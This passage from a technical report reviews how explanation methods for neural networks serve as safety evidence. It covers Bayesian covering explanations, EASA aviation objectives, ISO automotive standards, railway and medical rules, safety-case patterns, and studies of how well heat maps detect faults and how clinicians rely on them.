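Tree ensembles are harder to explain than single trees because the prediction depends on a combination of leaves from different trees. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can take exponential time in the worst case, as it can for neural networks. But every test in a tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold, so each feature's values fall into a limited number of intervals. Researchers can therefore write the ensemble as a logical formula and give it to a standard solver, whereas a verifier for neural networks must also handle sums of continuous quantities inside each layer.

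### Bayesian neural networks

Training a Bayesian neural network gives a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. This distribution reflects how much uncertainty about the weights remains given the data. To make a prediction, the software draws many sets of weights and combines the outputs they produce. Each set defines an ordinary network with its own explanation, so one input has a distribution of explanations.

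In a doctoral thesis at Oxford, Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, extended sufficient feature sets to such networks. The starting point is an optimal robust explanation, a sufficient set with the lowest cost, for example the fewest words. The Bayesian version has three steps:

1. Draw N networks from the distribution and keep those that predict the class under study.
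2. Use a verifier to find all the optimal robust explanations of each network. Together, these collections form the Bayes-optimal robust explanation.
3. Find the set that appears in the most collections. This is the covering explanation, and the share of collections that contain it is its covering probability.

In the toy braking system, suppose the weight of 2 on the first hidden unit is uncertain, and three draws give 1.8, 2 and 2.4. At (2, 1), with each reading able to change by up to 0.6, {x1} is sufficient in all three networks, but {x2} is sufficient only in the last two, since f can fall to 2.92 in the first network. The covering explanation is therefore {x1}, with a covering probability of 1. In the original network, {x1} and {x2} were equally valid, so a developer who accounts for the uncertainty in the weights has a reason to prefer {x1}.

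Falconmore tested the method on 50 film reviews with 100 sampled networks and found an average covering probability of 0.63. For "a fluid and mesmerizing sequence of images", the words "fluid" and "mesmerizing" had a covering probability of 1. For another review, the covering explanation was only a filmmaker's name, also with a probability of 1. A name should not decide whether a review is positive, so this explanation revealed a bias shared by all the sampled networks.

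The method also works with heat maps, by turning the highest-scoring pixels into a set. Different networks rarely agreed on exactly the same pixels, so the covering probabilities were very low at first. Falconmore then accepted any set whose total relevance exceeded a threshold, which raised the probabilities considerably, partly because this definition is looser.

Because the networks are random draws, the explanation is repeatable only with a fixed seed. With 100 draws, the estimated probability for a set chosen in advance is within 0.14 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. But the covering explanation is the most frequent set in the sample, so its estimated probability tends to be too high. A developer can correct this by measuring the probability again on new draws. A covering probability of 0.63 also means that the proof holds for only 63 percent of the drawn networks, so the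 combined prediction is not proven to stay the same when the other words change.

### What carries over and what must be rebuilt

The same definitions apply to every model family. Contributions can add up to a difference in output, and a feature set can be sufficient, whether the features are pixels, tokens, bonds or table columns. An assessor can also run the same basic checks on any model: compute the explanation twice, compare the total of the contributions with the output, and remove the highest-ranked features.

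Each model family needs its own definition of removing a feature. For a transformer, an explanation method can replace a token with an end-of-text token or a vector of zeros, or have the model skip it. A tree can follow both branches at a split on a missing feature. These choices replace the choice of baseline for images and affect the results just as much. Methods that pass relevance backward also need a rule for every new operation, and proofs need a verifier or solver that can handle the model.

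*Always Keep Your Promises* reduces this work by defining rules for basic operations, such as multiplication and addition, instead of whole layers, so the same rules can apply to a new architecture built from the same operations. But the results depend more directly on how the software arranges those operations, so a developer should compare explanations before and after a software update even if the weights have not changed.

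## What standards and regulators ask of explanations

Aviation has more detailed official guidance on explaining neural networks than the car, rail and medical device industries. Some of it covers the local explanations described in earlier sections, but much of it covers who needs an explanation and what data an investigator will need after an accident.

### Aviation: two audiences

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its expectations in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper lists objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them. It is not law, but EASA can use it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

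EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by their audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who certify it and the investigators who examine accidents. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. For the first audience, the main objectives are:

- **EXP-01:** identify everyone other than end users who needs explanations, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise.
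- **EXP-02:** describe what each of these groups needs.
- **EXP-03:** identify and document explanation methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole, for single outputs, or for both.
- **EXP-04:** design the system to indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty.
- **EXP-09:** record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after operation, and provide a way to retrieve it.

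EXP-05 to EXP-08 require the system to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and require the developer to record the results.

Under EXP-02, explanations should support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of bias that remains after training, and the absence of unintended behaviour. Local explanations help most with the first two. An attribution can connect a braking decision to a pedestrian, and heat maps for many pictures can reveal a bias, such as reliance on dark corners in the melanoma photographs. But a local explanation covers only one input, or at most a stated range around it, so even thousands of heat maps that reveal no problem cannot show that a network never behaves in unintended ways.

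Explanations can expose unintended behaviour. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a part shaped much like a traffic cone. The report is a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software.

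### The status of saliency maps

Under EXP-03, EASA mentions saliency maps, local approximation and pictures of a network's internal activations as ways to explain single outputs. It calls these examples illustrative because they mainly suit convolutional networks that process images, and it expects them to change as research and standards progress. A developer therefore cannot treat the mention of saliency maps as approval.

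Issue 02 takes these examples from Cima and colleagues, who point out that guided backpropagation failed the test with randomised weights, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. They warn that using such methods blindly can create false confidence, and recommend setting precise requirements first. EASA's objectives fit this advice, since the applicant defines the need for explanation under EXP-02 before selecting a method under EXP-03.

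EASA also considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, its term for documented control over a network's data, training and verification. A convincing heat map cannot make up for poor test results or unsuitable training data.

### Explaining an accident afterwards

Under EXP-09, EASA expects recording to start automatically, no later than when the system starts. The recorded data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and identify any breakdown in communication between the system and its user. A system on board an aircraft needs to store this data in crashworthy memory.

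These records may also allow investigators to recompute an explanation, but only if they are precise enough. Suppose the toy braking system reads (1.01, 1.00) and the recorder rounds both readings to one decimal place. The gradient at the original input is (3, 1), but at the recorded input, (1.0, 1.0), it is (2, 2). A deterministic method would return the same wrong explanation every time. Investigators would also need the exact weights and the settings of the explanation method, which EASA's suggestions for EXP-09 do not mention.

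### Explanations for pilots and controllers

In objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19, EASA asks for explanations to end users that are understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. A system that only helps a pilot notice other aircraft needs no explanations beyond those of existing equipment, but one that recommends a diversion needs more because the pilot has to judge the recommendation. In an emergency, the explanation can come after the action, since the pilot may have no time to read it first.

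One of EASA's examples of relevant content is the weight the system gave to each factor in its decision. This is essentially a feature attribution, so the choice of method and baseline could affect what a pilot sees.

EASA's EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's task. This comes closest to a requirement for faithfulness, but EASA does not define validity there or suggest a test for it. It does give detailed suggestions for relevance, level of detail and timing.

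### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to EASA's task description, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work is based on Issue 02. The consultation lasted three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

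The proposal creates a general framework for all of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would connect the framework to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of guidance and rulemaking continuing until 2027.

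Industry is also writing a standard, ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes it as the first aviation standard dedicated to AI and gives its target date as December 2026. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework, in which explainability is one of four main parts.

### Road vehicles: the kind of evidence matters

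ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are especially relevant to AI in cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a system's design is inadequate for some situation, even if nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and treats explainability as a safety-related property. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) examines which explanation methods can produce the evidence these documents call for.

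ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition, such as glare, can expose a fault or weakness in an AI component and lead to an error that spreads through the system. Its rules on safety analysis require developers to identify these errors, faults and weaknesses. ISO 21448 also requires work on triggering conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, but neither document prescribes a single explanation method.

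Priyadershi and colleagues combined these documents with ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, and AMLAS, a guide to machine learning assurance from the University of York. They derived 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life:

| Stage | What an explanation should provide |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | H1: a directed chain from cause to effect; H2: the size of the effect; H3: control for other causes; H4: a list of triggering conditions |
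| Data management | D1: gaps in the dataset; D2: evidence on its completeness and representativeness; D3: links from triggers and weaknesses to data requirements |
| Runtime monitoring | RT1: a signal available during operation; RT2: detection of anomalies; RT3: a continuously updated safety indicator |
| Incident investigation | I1: the location of the fault; I2: a distinction between root cause and symptom; I3: whether the trigger was known; I4: support for updating the assurance case |

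The other five criteria cover safety requirements (two), model development (one) and verification (two).

They then scored six types of explanation on whether their output could satisfy each criterion in principle:

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
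| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model represents variables as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. It satisfies H1 because it contains these arrows. SHAP does not satisfy H1 because it outputs a list of contributions, which has no arrows however accurate it is.

Priyadershi and colleagues compared methods at each stage by giving two points for each criterion a method satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. They then subtracted the best non-causal score from the best causal score and divided by the maximum. The resulting gap was (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5 percent for hazard identification, 50 percent for data management and for incident investigation, and zero or negative at the other four stages. They consider causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30 percent, which is the case at the first three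 of these stages. Lowering any single score by one step does not change the verdict for those three.

SHAP remained suitable for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM only for verification. The rubric did not score explanations that identify sufficient feature sets, so it does not show which stages of safety assurance could use proofs about a network.

The verdicts depend heavily on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" evidence to mean evidence about what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They classify SHAP as purely associational, meaning that it describes what occurs together. This seems too strict for questions about the network alone, because computing Shapley values involves changing the network's inputs and running it again, which is an intervention.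 But Shapley values do not describe a chain of events, and could not show whether glare had caused a wrong sensor reading.

### What happened when they tried the methods

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried three of the six methods on one of the company's driving models. They used 1,996 real driving clips and altered them in seven ways, including fog, rain, a blocked sensor and changes in brightness.

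The causal model performed much worse than one might expect from its rubric score. With the strictest statistical setting, it linked only three of the seven alterations to changes in the car's path. A looser setting added fog, but no setting tested linked motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. A simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips found effects for all seven. Diagnoses of the root cause from later signals were correct 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for always guessing the most common cause.

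In a silent failure, the car's path changed but the model's written reasons did not. SHAP ranked the actual alteration among its top five features in 52.9 percent of the silent failures examined. In one case, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when a change in brightness shifted its path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth, while the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause. The SHAP result is also weak evidence about the driving model, because the underlying predictions explained only about 12 percent of the variation in how far the path shifted.

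Each method produced the expected type of output, but Priyadershi and colleagues call this a sanity check rather than a validation. They scored the rubric themselves, using their own interpretation of five criteria, and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring. A causal model with wrong arrows would still get full marks for H1. They accept that a method such as SHAP can help find candidate causes to investigate, as long as the developer does not present it as the causal evidence.

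### Railways

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that the rail industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. Functions at the highest safety level must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, while AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent. These figures measure different things, but they show that test accuracy falls far short of the evidence a railway needs.

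Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that explanation research focuses on images, although railways rely heavily on tables and time series. Sensor readings in such data are often correlated, which can make SHAP misrepresent how the model reached its decision. They want developers to record and check the mathematical assumptions behind any explanation that safety or regulation depends on.

They conclude that, at present, the only safe way to guarantee a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that people can interpret directly, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. Such a model needs no separate explanation method, but people can still misread it, as with the path through the braking tree that tested x2 first. They also give little weight to proofs about more complicated models.

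Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider causal methods promising but too immature for full use in products. The pilot on driving clips supports this view, even though its rubric favours causal methods.

### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act requires more transparency from high-risk systems but does not prescribe explanation methods. Article 13 requires that organisations using such a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe, where applicable, what it can do to help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools.

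Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation might meet this duty without feature attribution, for example by describing the decision process and main reasons in words.

For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act mostly imposes these duties through changes to each sector's laws rather than directly, which is why EASA is writing its own rules. The high-risk requirements can apply directly to some other products, including medical devices.

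The EU has postponed these requirements. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amended rules in June. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

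Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how standards organisations write them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An international document, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), already describes explanation methods and gives guidance on when they apply.

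The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which predates the AI Act, has no specific requirement to explain a neural network's predictions. But Annex I requires software in medical devices to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. If a device displays a heat map to a doctor as part of its normal function, the manufacturer would probably have to show that the map is repeatable too. The requirement would not clearly cover a heat map that a developer computes only for the approval documents.

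### No explicit requirement for determinism

None of EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-19 requires a deterministic explanation method. The illustrative methods include local approximation, and Cima and colleagues' example of this is LIME, a randomised method. Repeatability is also absent from the criteria that Priyadershi and colleagues set out for road vehicles and from the AI Act's articles on explanation.

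Aviation software standards assume that the system itself, not an explanation of it, behaves deterministically. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neural networks do not fit this assumption. However, a trained network with fixed weights can return the same output for the same input. The harder problem is that its behaviour comes from training data, so engineers cannot trace each part of that behaviour to a written requirement.

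The case for determinism therefore rests on practical needs, such as reconstructing a decision after an accident. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If authorities applied the same principle to explanation software, a deterministic calculation would be easier to check.

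### No threshold for faithfulness

None of these provisions sets a minimum score for faithfulness. EXP-17 requires validity but specifies no measure of it, and the road-vehicle rubric does not settle whether an explanation's content is correct. Cima and colleagues also summarise draft principles from the US standards institute NIST, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. That principle describes faithfulness well but includes no test or pass mark.

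A universal faithfulness threshold would currently be hard to justify, because faithfulness tests often disagree. A developer and an authority could still agree on a threshold for one system if they fixed the test, the replacement values and the set of inputs in advance. EASA's approach would allow this, because EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context.

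## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A developer and an authority who agree on how to test an explanation must still decide what the explanation proves about safety. In a safety case, the developer states which claim each piece of evidence supports. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. A claim such as "this system is acceptably safe" is too broad to test directly, so developers break it into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough to check.

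For the toy braking system, the sub-claims might be that the sensors are accurate, that the network brakes whenever an obstacle is close, that it responds to the obstacle and not to something that often appears beside one, and that the brakes work in time. A local explanation is evidence only about the third sub-claim, so it can't show, for example, that the brakes work.

Developers often draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, called goals, and circles for evidence, called solutions. Other symbols show the context, the assumptions and the strategy for splitting a goal. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), the meaning of these diagrams remains largely informal. A person therefore has to check whether a heat map supports the goal it is drawn under.

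### A pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable enough

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument with blanks to fill in. The top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer first has to say what "interpretable" means here, since it could mean that people can follow the whole model or only that they can identify the inputs behind one decision. The developer then argues three points:

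- Method: it provides the type of explanation that the claim requires, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- Context: the explanation reaches the right people, in the right setting, at the right time.
- Format: those people can understand it.

The need for explanations depends on how a system is used. Ward and Habli note that a diagnostic system may need to explain every diagnosis to a doctor, while a self-driving car may need to explain a decision only after an incident.

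Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system for eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can compare the map with the scan before they consider the diagnosis. Ward and Habli claim only that the logic of the whole system is transparent, and they call this faithful by definition because the system's structure is its own explanation. That is true of the order of the steps, but the structure does not show why the diagnostic network turned a particular map into a particular diagnosis.

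The pattern has no separate claim about repeatability. A developer could argue that LIME provides the right type of explanation and is faithful enough, even though an assessor who reran it could get different numbers. If someone else has to check the evidence, the developer should add a claim that an independent party can reproduce the explanation.

### Weaning patients from ventilators

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built part of a safety case for a network that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube (extubation) too early can require emergency reinsertion, while removing it too late prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The network uses 25 features,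 such as heart rate and sedation level, to predict readiness in the next hour. An output above 0.5 means ventilation should continue.

Jia and colleagues first had to justify using a neural network that people cannot interpret directly. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The convolutional network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808.

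Jia and colleagues then had to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator. For the other network, they estimated how much each training record had helped or harmed the prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube again, so they excluded such patients from training. They based this decision on one test patient, which is weak evidence for a choice that affects every later prediction.

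They used DeepLIFT to find out which features the chosen network relied on, averaging the contributions over the whole dataset. The reference input had the lowest value of every feature in the data. Sedation level had the largest average contribution, followed by the oxygen fraction in the supplied air, the type of ventilation and two airway pressures. These features matched published weaning criteria and clinicians' opinions. Ethnicity, gender and age had contributions close to zero, as expected.

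Finally, they used a program called DiCE to look for counterfactuals, altered versions of one patient's record that would change the prediction. The original output was 0.93. All three counterfactuals changed the ventilator mode, lowered one pressure setting from 10 to 5, and recorded a successful trial of breathing without help:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Output | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
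| 1 | 5 | 0.44 | breathing rate 24 to 26, arterial oxygen pressure 124 to 108 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.17 | six features, including sedation level and heart rate |
| 3 | 5 | 0.36 | oxygen saturation 98 to 96, breath volume 541 to 560 |

Jia and colleagues connected these results to the claims as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Status in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | none in this study | open |
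| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC comparison | supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | influential training records | partly supported |
| The software is correct and repeatable | none in this study | open |
| The network performs well | AUC comparison | supported |
| The network is robust | counterfactuals for one patient | partly supported |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT averages, literature, clinicians | supported |

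### How strong the ventilator evidence is

The claim about clinically valid factors depends more than the others on feature attribution. Clinicians agreed with the ranking, which shows that it is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model. Jia and colleagues did not report a faithfulness test, such as deleting features or randomising the weights. If an untrained network had also ranked sedation first, the match with clinical expectations would have been weak evidence for the claim.

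Averaging also hides differences between patients. In the toy system, with both sensors at zero as the reference, DeepLIFT gives x1 and x2 contributions of 4.67 and 0.33 at (2, 1), and 1.33 and 2.67 at (1, 2). The averages are 3 and 1.5, which suggests that x1 matters twice as much as x2, but at (1, 2) x2 contributes twice as much as x1. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out if they are averaged with their signs. For example, if a network kept older women on the ventilator longer and older men for less time, the average contribution of age could be close to zero.

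DeepLIFT's reference is a patient with the lowest value of every feature, from blood pressure to age, who is unlikely to exist. The most deeply sedated patients in the data have the reference value for sedation, so DeepLIFT assigns sedation no contribution to their predictions, even if sedation was the main reason to keep them on the ventilator.

Jia and colleagues concluded that at least five features had to change to alter the prediction, and counted this as a sign of robustness for that patient. But DiCE found examples with five changes without proving that fewer would be insufficient. In the third counterfactual, the changes in oxygen saturation and breath volume are small, so the three changes common to every counterfactual might have been enough alone. Running the network once with just those three would have shown whether they were. A changed prediction would not necessarily be a weakness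 either, since a successful breathing trial is a good reason to reconsider the ventilator.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to establish robustness and that the network had not been used on a ward. They conclude that explanation methods have a valuable role but "are not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and they expect clinical trials will often be necessary. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adds that these methods describe a model without justifying it. For example, DeepLIFT can indicate that sedation influenced the network's output, but a clinician has to judge whether it should have.

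### Finding faults during development

Explanations have a better record at finding faults than at showing that there are none. Medical networks often learn from accidental clues. In pictures of moles, for example, sticking plasters appear mostly next to harmless ones, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign of health. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a way to find and remove such clues:

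1. Look for pictures with unusual explanations, or for unusual patterns inside the network, and ask experts whether they make medical sense.
2. From a few pictures with and without the suspicious object, compute a direction h in the network's internal space that represents it.
3. Score every picture by s = h · a(x), where a(x) is the list of the network's internal values for picture x. Inspect the highest-scoring pictures, correct the labels, and compute h again.
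4. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to explain s instead of the diagnosis. The heat map then shows where the object is.
5. Correct the network and test it again.

Pahde and colleagues applied this procedure to images of the skin and digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They found and reduced both planted and naturally occurring biases. Most of the steps can be partly automated, but in the first step an expert still has to recognise that something is wrong.

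Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well that works. They planted a clue, such as a hospital tag, in the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the clue to other pictures made it predict that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time. They then measured how closely heat maps of pictures with the tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match:

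| Pictures and method | Faulty network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network did not use it. On the dog pictures, an engineer could hardly have used the maps to tell the two networks apart. The methods did even worse when the clue was a blurred background instead of a visible object.

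Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' maps for pictures without the tag, because an engineer who does not know about a clue may look only at such pictures. They concluded that the maps gave no warning. For hand X-rays, however, the similarity between the maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the paper's own scale. An engineer would still have had no normal network for comparison, and ordinary retraining also changes heat maps.

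In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. When they did not know about the planted clue, the median rating of the faulty network was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, so the explanations made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the network. Among people who had been warned about the clue, only those using TCAV, which tests whether a network uses a concept that the user names, rejected it, with a median rating of 2. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise, was the only attribution method in this experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how people would do with deterministic ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism and argues that some methods may reveal unknown clues.

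Adebayo and colleagues advise starting from a suspicion. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag should generate explanations for images that contain the tag, for the class associated with it. Because these explanations can raise false alarms, the engineer should then add and remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

### Monitoring a system in operation

After approval, developers would like a warning when a network is about to fail, and one idea is to monitor its internal values. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared such monitors with ones that used only information available outside the network. For a network that maps lanes, a monitor trained on internal values predicted large errors with an AUC of 0.780, while one that used only the network's outputs reached 0.825. For a network that plans the car's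 path, the AUCs were 0.868 with internal values and 0.924 with the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

These monitors did not use feature attributions, but the same comparison would fairly test one that did. A warning based on a heat map drifting away from the road adds to the safety case only if it predicts failures that a simpler monitor misses.

A monitor can also explain its warnings by referring to the car's surroundings. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes how operating conditions affect the reliability of the car's perception. On recorded driving data, it improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available. Such an explanation is easier to turn into a safety measure than a heat map of pixels, because an operator can restrict the conditions in which the car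 drives.

### Investigating an incident

After an accident, investigators want to know what caused the decision and what would have prevented it. Suppose the toy system braked needlessly at (2, 1) and another car hit it from behind. The system always brakes when x1 is 2, so no reading from the second sensor would have prevented the braking. An x1 of 4/3 or less would have prevented it with x2 still at 1, so the investigators should examine the first sensor.

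Two recent projects apply this kind of reasoning to cars controlled by neural networks. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) adapts a formal theory of causes, which researchers had used for simpler systems such as image classifiers, to a car trained to avoid collisions. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds necessary explanations, which can help engineers avoid a repeat of the failure, and tests the approach in two driving simulators. Researchers can replay a failure in a simulator with one thing changed, but investigators of a real crash can do this only if the recorder stored enough data.

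Results on real driving data are less encouraging. In the NVIDIA pilot on altered driving clips, SHAP's ranking would often have led an investigator to look in the wrong place first.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that investigators who have the model can compare its weights with a known good copy and examine its internal values, while those who don't have to rely on its behaviour and on surrogate models. A safety case that depends on gradients, DeepLIFT or proofs about the network should therefore include an agreement that investigators will get the exact weights after an accident.

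### Explanations and misplaced reliance

When a system shows explanations to its users, the explanations become part of the system, and they can cause harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Few of the studies tested safety directly:

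| What the study measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Of the other four safety studies, two found that explanations made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the system's advice in 86 percent of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In both positive studies, the explanations were designed to counter blind trust, for instance by presenting opposing arguments. The evidence is weak overall, since the median study involved only ten clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies at high risk of bias.

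Some of the better studies suggest that heat maps give doctors little benefit beyond the prediction alone. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

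Other explanations improved users' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, but 20 got worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A developer therefore cannot assume that explanations will help users or that they will harm them. If users will see the explanations, the safety case needs a test with those users that includes wrong predictions.

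### What certification experts expect

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts in AI and certification, held between January and March 2024. The experts said they had successfully used explanations to find errors, check whether a model made sense and understand data. They also described explanations that nobody understood and methods whose results they could not reproduce. Many chose SHAP because it was easy to use, although they knew its weaknesses.

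They disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to matter little, because complex systems need complex explanations and performance limits already exist. Others, especially those who had found real faults using explanations, wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all of them doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. They expected uncertainty measures and the verification of specific properties to become more important.

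Two of the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but generally assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive, so either the manufacturer has to guarantee that it is correct or the certifier has to learn how to check it. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the interviews show a range of opinions but are not a representative survey.

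### Interpretable models, supporting evidence or proof

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque networks. Cynthia Rudin, whom Jia and colleagues cite, argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for railways, where engineers have built readable rule-based systems for interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes.

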